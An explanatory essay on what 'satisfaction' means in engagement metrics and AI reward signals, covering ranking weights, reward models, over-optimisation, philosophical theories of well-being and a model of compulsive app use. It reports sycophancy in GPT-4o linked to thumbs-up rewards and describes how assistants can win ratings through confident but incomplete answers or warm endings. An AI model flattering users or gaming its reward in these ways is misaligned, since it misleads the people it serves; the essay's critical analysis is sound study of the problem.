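# What "satisfaction" means in user metrics and AI reward signals

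## How a user's response becomes a training reward

Technology companies use the term "user satisfaction" for several measurements of people who use recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post) and chat assistants. These include clicks, minutes watched, survey answers and thumbs-up ratings. Companies show these numbers on dashboards and also train systems on them, which means that engineers adjust a system until users' responses to it score higher. A signal is any recorded response that a company counts or trains on.

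A hypothetical case shows why the name "satisfaction" causes trouble. Mara asks an assistant which documents her visa application needs. The assistant gives her a short, confident list that leaves out one form. She presses thumbs-up and sends everything off, and the consulate refuses the application. Suppose the assistant had instead given her a long, tedious answer that was full of conditions but entirely correct. She would have pressed thumbs-down, followed the list anyway, and gotten her visa.

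The company's records show a satisfied user in the case where Mara's visa failed and a dissatisfied one in the case where it came through. "User satisfaction" can refer to whether she got the visa she wanted, how she felt as she read the answer, or any view she has of how her life is going. Her thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an item rating, a judgment of one answer. It may be evidence about the other three, but it is distinct from them.

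Mara wasn't careless, since the incomplete list looked fine from everything she could see. The log recorded her thumbs-up within a second, but it never recorded the consulate's letter, which came weeks later.

### Recommenders: predict, weigh, rank

A recommender starts from a log of what each person saw and what they did next. Engineers train models on the log to predict, for a given user and a given item, how likely a click is, how long the person would watch, whether they would like it or share it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe the usual sequence on large video platforms. The system cuts the whole catalogue down to a short list of candidates, predicts several behaviours for each candidate, combines the predictions into a single score and sorts by it. Some further adjustment follows, to keep the list varied for instance. The combining step is often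 a weighted score:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a predicted behaviour and each w is a number that sets how much the behaviour counts.

X, formerly Twitter, made some of its own weights public in August 2026, when it released the code that ranks its default feed, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026). According to Social Media Today, which passed on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, a share in which the user copies the post's link was worth about 20 points, or 40 times a like. That puts a like at half a point. Take two invented posts. The model gives the first a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, so these two terms contribute 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.07. It gives the second only a 2% chance of a like but a 0.4% chance of a copied link, which makes 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.004 ×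 20 = 0.09. The second post ranks higher, although the user is five times less likely to like it. (The real score has many more terms.)

A company chooses such weights according to which behaviour it wants more of, not by studying what users want. *ReAlign* (2026), a technical paper on ranking, says its weights on clicks, watch time, likes and shares "encode product-level preferences". The size of a response can also matter before the weights are applied. In *SurvEval* (2026), which uses the same kind of sum, a positive example counts in training in proportion to its recorded value, so a long watch influences the prediction more than a short one.

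Platforms also adjust these weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, which discusses an earlier release of X's code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows X's releases, put a like at 0.708 points by December 2026 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. These figures are one person's reading of the code and may not be exact. If he is right, X's definition of "what users respond well to" changed between August and December even though the users had not changed.

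To decide whether a new version is better, a company runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the average of a chosen metric. Wu and colleagues ran such tests on YouTube for a system that replaces the hand-built formula with a small neural network. The network's inputs are the behaviour predictions and facts about the user and the video. The initial version beat the old ranking by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38), and a better model of how people click or give up while scanning a list added 0.66% (0.60 to 0.72). YouTube launched both.

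The 0.66% increase was in a metric of "long-term cumulative user satisfaction". The paper refers readers to an earlier article for the metric's definition. Random assignment makes it credible that the new ranking caused the increase, but it doesn't show that the metric measures satisfaction. An assistant that leaves awkward forms off visa lists could still win a statistically sound A/B test on thumbs ratings.

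### Assistants: fit a reward model, then train against it

A chat assistant writes its answers rather than sorting existing items, so its developers have to change what it tends to write. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Before launch, the company runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

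No company can ask a person to rate every response in a training run, so engineers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model's output then serves as the score. Training an assistant to raise this score is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most of the judgements are comparisons. A person, often a hired annotator with no visa at stake, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, engineers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recall, was developed for matches between players. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets it out as follows. Every item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the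 observed choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The chance that x beats y is x's share of the total, p(x) / (p(x) + p(y)). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, gives the usual form:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Suppose answer x has a score of 2 and answer y has a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will pick x over y in about 73 of 100 comparisons. With equal scores, the prediction is 50, and if x scores 3 points higher, it is about 95.

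To fit the reward model, engineers start with the known picks and adjust the model until its scores make those picks as probable as possible under the formula. If 90 of 100 people pick x over y, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. Real datasets usually have a great many pairs with perhaps one vote each, so the reward model, itself a language model that outputs a single number, has to learn which features of an answer go with being picked.

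The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a score can indicate that people would tend to pick one answer over another, but not that the answer is good. Sun and Shen argue that this is enough, because a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. But people can clearly prefer one of two lists even when each leaves out a form.

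There is also no term for why a person chose a response. One annotator checks both visa lists against the consulate's website and picks the complete one. Another picks the same list because it has headings, and a third because it sounds confident. Their choices become three identical rows in the dataset, and each row pushes r in the same direction by the same rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. People make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If enough labellers do this, r partly measures confidence, even though the reward model predicts their choices correctly.

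Pooling many people's choices also loses the distinction between indecision and disagreement. A 73% win rate for x could mean that everyone picks x about three times in four, or that 73% of people always want x and the other 27% cannot stand it. The fitted difference is 1 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model of this type can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading one group's wishes against another's that nobody openly adopted. The survey also notes that the model approximates human preferences, not the "true" reward, which nobody observes.

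Thumbs ratings need slightly different handling because Mara rated one answer without comparing it to another. The simplest method is to train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up from the conversation and use that probability as the score. The model still learns only which answers people give a thumbs-up, because the data doesn't include their reasons.

The reward model can then score millions of answers that neither Mara nor any other user has read, on visas or any other topic. Training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score highly.

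### Proxies and over-optimisation

A proxy is a signal that someone uses in place of something they don't measure directly. If the goal is for people to get their visas, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a proxy for that goal. A reward model fitted to those ratings is a proxy for the ratings, so it is two steps removed from the goal. Proxies can still be useful. Most confident answers about visas may well be correct, in which case an assistant that learns from the ratings will improve for a while in the way its developers hoped.

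A reward model's errors matter more when a system optimises harder for its score. Suppose a program draws several answers from an assistant and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates answers of that type. With four answers, the winner is probably one of the better ones. With thousands, the program has far more chances to draw an answer that the reward model badly overrates, and it keeps that answer. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy, here the reward model's score, so far that it stops tracking what it stood for or moves against it.

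In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in what became the standard way. They could not ask people about every answer, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have shifted. Beyond some divergence, the score stalled or fell. This is why developers commonly limit how far an assistant can diverge from its starting model during training.

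More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise that square root by about 40%. The pattern still held, though somewhat less closely, when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

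Both experiments address only part of Mara's problem. They treat one reward model's scores as correct and measure how far a second model, trained to imitate the first, departs from them. They don't test whether the answers the first model scores highly lead to visas. A reward model that predicted Mara's thumbs perfectly would still give the higher score to the list with the missing form, and more thumbs of the same kind would only reinforce that ranking.

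### Rewards that do not come from users

User feedback is one input among several in the training of current assistants. OpenAI says its reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification of model behaviour, and whether users like them. Only the last clearly depends on the user's response. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, note that post-training (everything after the first pass over a large body of text) now goes well beyond human feedback and often includes synthetic data that developers generate from a specification or constitution. They add that human feedback still has a central role, and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

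An assistant's developers must therefore decide, like the engineers at X, how much each signal should count. A correctness check could catch Mara's missing form, but only if someone has built one for visa questions and it counts for more than her rating. OpenAI writes that the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behaviour at the end of training. It believes that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to its model GPT-4o flattering users after an update in April 2025.

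## Three meanings of satisfaction

Whether Mara got her visa, how she felt, and how she thinks her life is going are separate facts. A signal can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other two, so each sense of "satisfaction" needs a definition that states what must be true for it to apply.

### What has to be the case

In the desire-fulfilment sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants to be the case is the case. If someone wants Mara to have a visa, for example, that desire is satisfied if she has one. Van Weelden (2018) defines a satisfied desire this way in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*. The person doesn't have to believe that what they wanted has come about, or feel anything about it. Heathwood makes this explicit in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that well-being consists in getting what one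 wants.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example in 1984. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears about it. Parfit has gotten what he wanted, although he feels no different and might well guess that the man had died.

Parfit told this story to question whether the stranger's recovery made his own life go better, which he found implausible. Heathwood reviews the replies. Mark Overvold counted only desires for things that require the person's own existence, which rules out the stranger's recovery but also a fan's desire for her team to win. Other philosophers require the person to be aware of the outcome, while Mark Lukas accepts that Parfit's life did go better. All of them agree that Parfit got what he wanted, but they disagree about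 whether it benefited him.

Felt satisfaction is an episode in someone's experience. It lasts for a while and can be stronger or weaker. Mara feels it for a minute or two after she reads the short list. Heathwood, in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, mentions John Peck, a former marine who lost all four limbs. Peck wrote that he was happy for a minute when he heard he might receive arm transplants, and then became very sad when he realised that someone else had died. Heathwood takes the remark at face value. Happiness of this kind can be this brief, and it can't change unless the person's experience changes.

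The belief behind the feeling can be false. In 1974 Robert Nozick described an experience machine that gives people a pleasant simulated life they believe is real. A woman in the machine who wants to write a great novel feels real pleasure at having written one, even though the novel doesn't exist. Philosophers use the machine mainly as an objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for us.

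A life-satisfaction judgement is a person's assessment of their whole life by their own standards. Researchers usually ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", and people answer from 0 to 10 (Plant, 2023, *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*). A person has this kind of satisfaction if they view their life favourably. An infant can be contented and get what it wants, but it can't make such a judgement.

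The person's judgement depends partly on their standards, which can change. Plant imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England. His judgement falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, though nothing else in his life has changed. Plant uses the case to argue that well-being can't consist in such judgements. It also shows that a change in the score doesn't necessarily mean the person's circumstances have changed.

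People outside technology companies also mix these senses up. Plant complains that the *World Happiness Report* bases its well-known ranking of countries on life-satisfaction answers, although most people take "happiness" to mean a feeling.

### All eight combinations are possible

A person can have or lack each kind of satisfaction, which makes eight combinations, and the table gives a case for each. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant adapts the painter and the deceived partner from Daniel Haybron and Wayne Sumner. The small-town resident and the gloomy philosopher come from Haybron, whom Plant quotes. The case of the author comes from Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023). The table adds details so that each case has a definite desire, feeling and verdict.

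| Desire fulfilment | Felt satisfaction | Favourable judgement of life | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Mara wants a visa and gets it. She is delighted and thinks her life is going well. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A small-town resident wants a quiet Sunday by the river and has one. He enjoys it, but he longs for the city and thinks his life is going badly. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A philosopher prone to low moods wants to finish her book and does. She feels flat, but she values the work more than pleasure and judges her life a good one. |
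| Yes | No | No | An author under a repressive regime wants a foreign press to publish his smuggled manuscript. One does, to acclaim, but the news never reaches him. He is miserable and thinks he has wasted his life. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A woman wants a faithful partner. Hers is unfaithful and she has no idea. She is contented and thinks her life is going well. |
| No | Yes | No | Mara wants a complete list of documents. The short list leaves out a form, but it pleases her. She thinks her life is going badly, which is why she wants to move abroad. |
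| No | No | Yes | A painter wants galleries to show his work, and they refuse. He is poor and unhappy, but he judges that his life is going well because he spends it painting. |
| No | No | No | The consulate refuses Mara's visa. She is dejected and thinks her life has stalled. |

The cases of the philosopher and the author show that getting what one wants doesn't guarantee feeling pleased. The table also supports the stronger claim that even two of the three facts don't determine the third. Mara with her visa and the man by the river both got what they wanted and enjoyed it, yet they judge their lives in opposite ways.

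The three can still be related in practice. People who get what they want are often pleased, and people who are often pleased may well take a better view of their lives. But if an assistant's training rewards only pleased users, over-optimisation can make users more pleased without improving the other two kinds of satisfaction.

### Item ratings

The table has no column for Mara's thumbs-up, which is an item rating. Like a life-satisfaction judgement, it is a verdict she can reach by any standard she likes, such as accuracy, tone or speed.

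Item ratings can differ from all three kinds of satisfaction. Someone can rate a documentary about a famine highly and feel dreadful for the rest of the evening, or laugh through a prank video and then rate it as trash. Mara approved of a list that kept her from getting the visa, and a person who is content with her life can still press thumbs-down on a bad recipe.

The sum of someone's ratings of individual items doesn't measure their satisfaction with anything larger. A man can like every one of forty short videos and still think he wasted the evening watching them, without contradicting himself. He judges the evening partly by what else he could have done with it, such as calling his sister, which he didn't consider when judging each video.

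An item rating can still be evidence of any of the three, given a further assumption. Mara's thumbs-up is evidence that she felt pleased if we assume that she approves of what pleases her, which is often reasonable. It is evidence that she got what she wanted if we assume that she was in a position to know, but with visa documents she wasn't. It provides almost no evidence about her satisfaction with her life as a whole, because one answer rarely matters that much.

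### Which desires?

"Did the user get what she wanted?" is still an incomplete question, because people want many things at once and we have to decide which of those desires should count. Mara wants to get a visa, finish in five minutes and avoid reading a page of conditions.

Some desires are only means to an end. Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her ski trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Mara wants a list of documents in much the same way, so a count of fulfilled requests would credit the assistant for the list even if it didn't serve her purpose. The usual remedy is to count only what people want for its own sake, but Heathwood doubts that this always works. A father may badly want to see top grades on his son's report card, and seeing them seems good for him, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.

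In Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, the main distinction is between two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to act so as to get it. In the other sense the thing genuinely attracts her. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on well-being, and he supports this with cases in which people act without attraction:

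- Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no interest in hearing anything.
- Parfit imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug. Every morning she wakes with a very strong desire for another dose, and she always has one to hand. The drug gives her neither pleasure nor pain.
- A smoker resolves to quit and spends a month craving cigarettes. At every moment he most wants not to smoke, and at every moment he succeeds. It is a terrible month.
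- Two friends both crave the last slice of pizza. One of them says she couldn't eat another thing and lets her friend have it. She got the outcome she preferred, but she gave something up.

These cases matter for anyone who infers desires from behaviour. A man who opens an app forty times a day might be fond of it, or he might be acting compulsively, like the man with the radios, and a count of openings doesn't distinguish the two. Generosity can also mislead an observer. Someone who saw only that the friend passed up the pizza would conclude that the slice didn't appeal to her. Finding out what attracts people requires other evidence, such as their answers when asked whether they would get rid of the urge if they could.

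Parfit drew a different lesson from the addict. A simple count of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, implies that the injection makes her better off, because it gives her a strong new desire every day and fulfils it. He proposed counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict wants her dose each morning, but she doesn't want a life of wanting doses. Heathwood objects that some people never form global desires and that animals can't, yet things can go well or badly for them. Whichever remedy one prefers, the case is a problem for product metrics, because a company that creates a daily craving and meets it will do very well on any metric that counts how often users get what they want.

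Another question is whether to count what people actually want or what they would want if they knew more. Heathwood gives the example of badly wanting a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard response, which goes back to Henry Sidgwick, is to count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. Heathwood presumably wouldn't want the pie if he appreciated the facts about his allergy.

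Defining a person's good by her informed desires also has problems. James Griffin pointed out that he might like caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with his palate as it is, would not benefit him. Some philosophers therefore define a person's good as what her informed self would want for her actual self. But an informed self might feel contempt for an ignorant one and wish her ill. If we stipulate that the informed self wants what is good for the actual self, the definition becomes circular.

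Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* defends the use of actual desires. He argues that eating the pie fulfils one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. The pie is therefore bad for the eater overall, and showing this doesn't require imagining what a better-informed version of him would want.

Mara's short list fails under both approaches, but they require different data. With actual desires, an analyst has to find out what else Mara wanted and whether it happened, which means finding out about the visa. With informed desires, the analyst has to estimate what she would have chosen had she known about the missing form, and nobody observes that choice. Asking her again after the consulate's letter arrives comes close, but an analyst who guesses instead can easily end up with what the company thinks Mara should want rather than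 what she would want herself.

Finally, desires change. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and then, as the day approaches, strongly wanting not to. Skydiving would fulfil the old desire and frustrate the current one. So a record of fulfilment needs to show when the person had the desire as well as when the outcome occurred, particularly when an assistant acts on instructions given months earlier.

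### Is pleasure itself a matter of desire?

Heathwood has a theory of happiness that brings felt satisfaction much closer to desire fulfilment than the table suggests. To be happy that p, he argues, is to desire p and believe p, with both attitudes active in one's mind at the time. Wayne Davis had proposed a similar account, and both call this state subjective desire satisfaction. It differs from actual desire satisfaction in only one respect:

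- Actual: S desires p, and p is the case.
- Subjective: S desires p, and S believes that p is the case.

Unhappiness works in the same way, with aversion in place of desire. A person's overall happiness at a time is then a sum:

H = (d₁ + d₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Each d is the strength of her desire for something she believes is true, and each a is the strength of her aversion to something she believes is true. She is happy if H is above zero. Suppose Mara believes that her application is complete, which she wants with strength 8, and that the fee is high, which she dislikes with strength 3. H is then 5. When the refusal arrives, she believes that she has no visa, which she dislikes with strength 8, and she still dislikes the fee, so H falls to −11. The form was missing all along, but this didn't affect H until she found out.

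Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* uses the same idea to explain pleasure, which it identifies with the subjective satisfaction of desire. If this is right, the most plausible form of hedonism and the most plausible desire theory of well-being are the same theory.

According to one theory, being happy about something amounts to wanting it and believing that one has it. Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, examined Davis's version of this theory, and he later raised an objection using the example of a woman named Lois. She is taking some children around a museum, in a neutral mood, when she hears a visitor remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. Lois wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur, and she is very confident that she won't be. According to the theory, she should cheer up a little, but she doesn't.

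Heathwood takes this seriously, and he uses Lois as a problem for desire theories of well-being too. His remedy is to distinguish merely preferring something from finding it genuinely attractive. Lois prefers not to be eaten by a dinosaur, but an afternoon without dinosaurs doesn't particularly appeal to her. A theory of happiness can use the same remedy, but attraction already sounds a good deal like a feeling, and if we can identify it only by noticing what pleases people, then desire hasn't explained pleasure.

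Forrester accepts that beliefs matter but rejects the further claim, defended by Heathwood (2005) in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, that well-being consists in believing that one's desires are satisfied. If it did, self-deception would be the efficient way to improve one's life whenever a false belief is easier to produce than the thing desired. Forrester compares someone whose desires are all satisfied but who believes none are with someone whose desires are all unsatisfied but who believes all are. He thinks neither is well off, because a person benefits only when she wants something, has it and is aware of having it. Heathwood accepts what his view implies about the experience machine, so the disagreement depends largely on how bad that implication seems.

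The theory of happiness matters more for measurement than the dispute about well-being. If Heathwood is right about happiness, felt satisfaction depends on Mara's beliefs, so an assistant can produce it either by helping her get what she wants or by leading her to think she has it. Even a perfectly accurate measure of her feelings at that moment cannot distinguish the two. That requires checking whether p is true, here by learning what the consulate decided.

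The theory also suggests why a confident answer might please people more than a careful one. Davis holds that a desire contributes to happiness as soon as the person is more than 50% confident that she has what she wants. Heathwood suspects that 51% confidence adds no happiness and that she must outright believe she has it, though he calls this only a hypothesis. If he is right, telling Mara "these are the documents you need" gives her something to be happy about, while telling her "these are probably the documents you need" may not, even if both answers are equally accurate.

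### Is a judgement about one's life a matter of desire?

Plant argues that the theory that well-being consists in life satisfaction is a desire theory, one that counts only Parfit's global desires. Philosophers usually treat it as a rival to desire theories.

He says the reason to believe that life satisfaction is what matters is that each person is the authority on what makes her own life go well. Someone who counts only global desires has the same reason, since it is up to each of us what we want our lives to be like. He then asks how anyone could judge how her life is going except by forming a view of how she wants it to go and comparing that with how it is going. If there is no other way, a favourable judgement and the fulfilment of one's global desires are the same thing.

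The obvious reply, based on Haybron's position, is that life satisfaction is an attitude, while desire satisfaction is a state of the world. If you want there to be cheese on the moon and someone puts some there without telling you, you have what you want but are no more satisfied than before. Plant answers that this contrast is too crude, because either kind of theory can be only about mental states or can also include conditions about the world. Heathwood's desire theory is entirely about mental states, but Sumner's life-satisfaction theory includes a condition about the world, so a person who is content only because she doesn't know about her partner's affairs isn't doing well.

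Plant's answer works for theories of well-being, since theorists can add whatever conditions they like, but not for a rating from 0 to 10. The deceived woman reports her attitude, so she will answer 9 whether or not her partner is faithful. Sumner can decline to count her 9 as well-being, but a researcher who has only the survey answers can't distinguish it from anyone else's 9.

Another of Haybron's observations is a bigger problem for the merger. Being satisfied with something often means finding it good enough, and a person can find her life good enough without having the life she wants. A woman who wanted above all to be a concert pianist might teach the piano instead and sincerely say that she can't complain. She is satisfied, though she knows her global desire is unfulfilled. Plant replies that he means a judgement of how one's life is going overall, not of whether it is good enough.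 That protects his theory, but the usual survey question contains the word "satisfied", and some people may well answer it as the piano teacher would. Plant doesn't claim to have proved that the two theories are the same, and he invites anyone who sees a difference to explain it.

If he is right, or nearly right, a life-satisfaction score is a person's own estimate of whether she is getting the things she wants most in her life as a whole. That estimate may conflict with a record of the smaller wants she acts on every day. Parfit's addict gets her dose every morning, so a log of her behaviour would show only successes, but she could still rate her life a 2.

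### Kahneman's three utilities

In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a related distinction when he argued that economists were using "utility" for several different things. Decision utility is the weight an option has in a person's choices, which an observer infers from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience is while it lasts. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been.

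Experienced utility is felt satisfaction with a method of adding it up. If u(t) is how good someone feels at moment t, the utility of a whole episode is the area under the curve:

U = ∫ u(t) dt

An hour of mild pleasure can therefore outweigh a minute of delight.

People don't remember episodes in this way. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. About two-thirds said they would rather repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

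Kahneman's explanation was that people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 5 over the extra half minute. The total pain is 60 × 8 = 480 in the short trial and 480 + 30 × 6.5 = 675 in the long one. But the average of the worst moment and the last moment is 8 for the short trial and only 6.5 for the long one, so the long trial leaves the better memory. (These pain scores are invented, but the pattern is the one that Kahneman proposed.)

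Among the measures companies use, the item rating a person gives at the end of a video or conversation is closest to remembered utility, because both are judgements of an episode that has just finished. If the rule about peaks and endings also holds for conversations, an assistant could improve its ratings by closing warmly, even after a tedious half hour. A life-satisfaction judgement also involves looking back, but it covers a whole life and depends on the person's standards as well as her memories, so evidence about how people remember 90 seconds of cold water doesn't necessarily apply to it.

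Decision utility corresponds to desire in the behavioural sense. It covers whatever moves people to act, as in the examples of the radios, the injections and the polite refusal of pizza. It can also depend on a misleading memory. The cold-water volunteers chose the trial with more pain because they remembered it as less painful.

None of Kahneman's three utilities corresponds to desire fulfilment. An analyst could know what Mara chose that evening, how she felt at each moment of her conversation with the assistant, and how she rated the conversation when it ended. The analyst would still have to ask the consulate, or Mara a few weeks later, whether she got her visa.

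## What clicks, watch time and return visits record

A company knows more about Mara's choices than about anything else in her life, because it logs each time she opens a video app or writes to an assistant. Engagement means use of a system as recorded in these logs. Since the logs show what people did, engagement is direct evidence of desire in the behavioural sense. Inferring anything more requires a further assumption, which differs for each kind of event.

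### Four events in the log

A click shows that someone opened an item after seeing its title or thumbnail, which is evidence that they wanted what the preview led them to expect. They hadn't yet seen the item, so a click is evidence of desire fulfilment only if previews are accurate. A headline that promises a cure for back pain gets the same click whether it leads to useful exercises or an advertisement. The click also depends on what else was on the screen, so someone who opens the least dull of five dull videos leaves the same record as someone who has found a favourite.

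Watch time is the number of seconds an item played. It is evidence of felt satisfaction because people tend to turn off what bores or upsets them, but this assumes that the person was watching and was willing to turn the item off. Autoplay weakens the assumption because the next video starts without the viewer choosing it, and she may have fallen asleep. Longer items also collect more watch time, so a twenty-minute video with one minute of useful instructions can easily outscore a one-minute video with the same instructions. In a chat assistant, the nearest equivalent is the number of messages. If Mara needs nine messages to get a complete list of documents, she appears more engaged in the log than if she had gotten it in one.

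Replies and shares take more effort than watching, so they are better evidence that an item mattered to the user, but they don't show in what way. People reply to correct a mistake and share a post to make fun of it, so treating a share as evidence that the user was glad to see a post means assuming that she approved of it. A share may also reflect what she wants her friends to see, which can differ from what she wants to see herself. At X, where a copied link counted 40 times as much as a like, that difference could have a large effect on the ranking.

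A return visit shows that an account active one week was active again the next. It could be evidence that the user got what she wanted, since she has had some time to see the results. Mara might well stop using an assistant if its list kept her from getting a visa. This inference assumes that people come back because earlier visits helped them and stay away otherwise.

Clicks, watch time and return visits are not good evidence of how satisfied a person is with her life. She might watch videos all evening because her life is going well and she has the time, or because it is going badly and she wants to forget about it.

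### The case for engagement

The best argument for using these signals anyway is what economists call revealed preference. If someone picks one thing over another, she probably prefers it.

A recommender needs a great deal of data to predict how each user will respond to each item, and choices provide orders of magnitude more of it than surveys do, according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Choices also require users to give something up. If Mara spends twenty minutes on a video, she can't spend them on anything else, but she gives up nothing by saying in a survey that she would like more documentaries. And a log of her choices doesn't depend on the wording of a question or on how she would like to appear.

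What people say they want can be a poor guide to what they watch. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that one of them chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a biopic of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite a study of the rental service Quickflix, which found that people watched DVDs in an order that differed from the preferences they had stated by adding films to a queue. A recommender that relied on the choice of *Lawrence of Arabia* would have kept suggesting long biopics to someone who didn't watch them.

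Companies also have a financial reason to count engagement. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), the vast majority of social media platforms' revenue comes from advertising, which depends on people viewing and clicking ads. A company would therefore track engagement even if it were unrelated to satisfaction, so the popularity of these metrics is not evidence of a connection.

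### An impulsive self and a deliberating self

Kleinberg and colleagues set aside the advertising motive and imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. They show that it can still harm users if it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will move it out of reach.

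In their model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control of her behaviour. The deliberating self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value v from each item, but only while it is still interested, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. By staying, it gives up the outside option W, the value she could have gained in the same time by doing something else. Each item therefore brings it a net value of v − W while its interest lasts and −W afterwards.

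The impulsive self reacts only to the item the user has just seen. With probability p, that item has enough "moreishness" that the user goes straight on to the next one. The deliberating self can close the app only when this doesn't happen.

On average, then, the user is interested for 1/(1 − q) items and stays for another p/(1 − p) that she no longer wants. Adding these up gives the expected length of a session, T, and her expected utility from it, S:

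T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the deliberating self foresees this and never opens the app, so both are zero.

When nothing on the platform has any pull, p is 0 and the last term drops out of both equations. S then equals T × (v − W), so for items of a given value, longer sessions mean users are better off. The revealed-preference argument holds in this case.

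Suppose Mara opens a video app, with W = 1, v = 3, q = 1/2 and p = 0. She watches two videos on average, and her utility is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. The company tests two changes. One ends every video on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 1/2. The other offers more varied videos, which keeps her interested longer and raises q to 2/3.

| Version of the app | q (interest continues) | p (pull) | Videos per session | Mara's utility |
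|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cliffhangers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| More variety | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by half, so a company that judges changes by session length would launch either. But the cliffhangers leave Mara worse off, because she now watches one video per session that she doesn't want.

More detailed records of session length wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Suppose one app has q = 3/4 and p = 1/2, and another has q = 1/2 and p = 3/4. Swapping q and p doesn't affect session length in the model, so both apps average five videos per session and have the same proportion of sessions of every length. But Mara's utility is 7 on the app that holds her interest and 1 on the app that hooks her.

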